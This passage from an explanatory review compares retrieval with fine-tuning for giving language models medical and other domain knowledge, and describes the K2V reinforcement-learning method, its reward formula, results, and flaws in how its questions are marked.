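The main alternative is *retrieval*, in which a program finds the record relevant to the user's question and adds it to the prompt. The student doesn't have to memorise the fact, and a correction to the record takes effect immediately. If the metformin limits changed, a fine-tuned student would keep giving the old ones until someone retrained it.

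KG-SFT outscored retrieval on the medical exams, but the comparison wasn't fair because the retrieval methods used a model without exam training. Four methods that gave Llama 2 7B facts from a graph at answer time averaged between 28.8% and 30.9%, compared with 41.8% for KG-SFT. Plain fine-tuning on questions and answers, without a graph, also beat all four, at 33.1%. A fair test would add retrieval to the fine-tuned model. Llama 2 is also a weak model from 2023, and newer ones should make better use of the facts in their prompts.

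Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on film questions from MetaQA that require three steps through a graph. KG-SFT scored 64.5% and the best retrieval method 61.2%. MetaQA had the lowest share of correct items in Zhang and colleagues' audit, so a three-point lead is very weak evidence that KG-SFT is better.

The best evidence on reducing false statements favours retrieval. In the clinical-trial experiment by Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues, giving the model a structured summary of the trial almost eliminated hallucinated answers. That experiment always supplied the right summary, but a real search will sometimes fail to find it. A search for "sugar tablets and bad kidneys", for instance, might miss the metformin record. Chen and colleagues caution in the GraphGen paper that a failed search can make hallucination worse.

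Retrieval doesn't teach a model to ask for an eGFR or explain a limit kindly, and DISC-MedLLM improved most in these skills. The two methods can therefore be combined, with dialogues teaching the student model how to use a record and retrieval supplying the record. IBM's chip-design assistant learned this way, from tidied answers paired with retrieved passages.

### Scoring answers against the knowledge base

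A knowledge base can also provide the marking scheme for *reinforcement learning*, in which the student writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The teacher then doesn't have to write an answer for the student to copy. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-to-Verification*, describe a method of this kind called K2V. It works like this:

1. A program builds a knowledge graph from ordinary text, using GraphGen's method.
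2. It takes three entities joined by two relations and hides one of the entities.
3. A model writes the chain as a sentence with a blank, and the hidden entity is the correct answer.
4. Another model writes a checklist of yes/no tests for good reasoning about that question.
5. The student reasons and answers. A program checks the answer, and a judge model goes through the checklist.

The total reward is

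$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{answer}} + \mathbb{1}(\hat{y} = y)\,p$$

Here *R*_format is at most 0.75, *R*_answer is 6 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *p* is the share of checklist items the reasoning passes. The indicator 𝟙(ŷ = *y*) is 1 if the student's answer matches the hidden entity and 0 otherwise. A well-formatted correct answer whose reasoning passes eight of ten checks scores 0.75 + 6 + 0.8 = 7.55. A wrong answer scores at most 0.75, because the student gets no reward for persuasive reasoning that leads to it.

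K2V raised scores in all three subjects that Yuan and colleagues tried. These are averages for models based on Qwen2.5 7B:

| Subject | Qwen's own fine-tuned version | Best rival method | K2V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 69.1% | 74.9% | 78.1% |
| Law | 66.3% | 65.5% | 68.5% |
| Medicine | 79.0% | 79.5% | 83.0% |

General skills changed little, with a gain of about six points on one reasoning test and a loss of about three on school-level maths. The comparisons were with other ways of making questions that a program can mark. None included a student model fine-tuned on dialogues from the same graph, so these results don't show whether a knowledge base is better used to make such questions or to make dialogues. The tests also measure knowledge and reasoning, not conversation.

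The method can produce questions that have several correct answers but accept only one. For example, it might combine the facts that metformin treats type 2 diabetes and that the disease can damage the kidneys into "____ treats type 2 diabetes, which can damage the kidneys." Several drugs fit, but only "metformin" earns points. An error in the graph is worse, because it becomes part of the marking scheme. If the graph listed rifampicin as an ingredient of metformin tablets, the student would lose points for giving the true ingredients and gain points for repeating the error.
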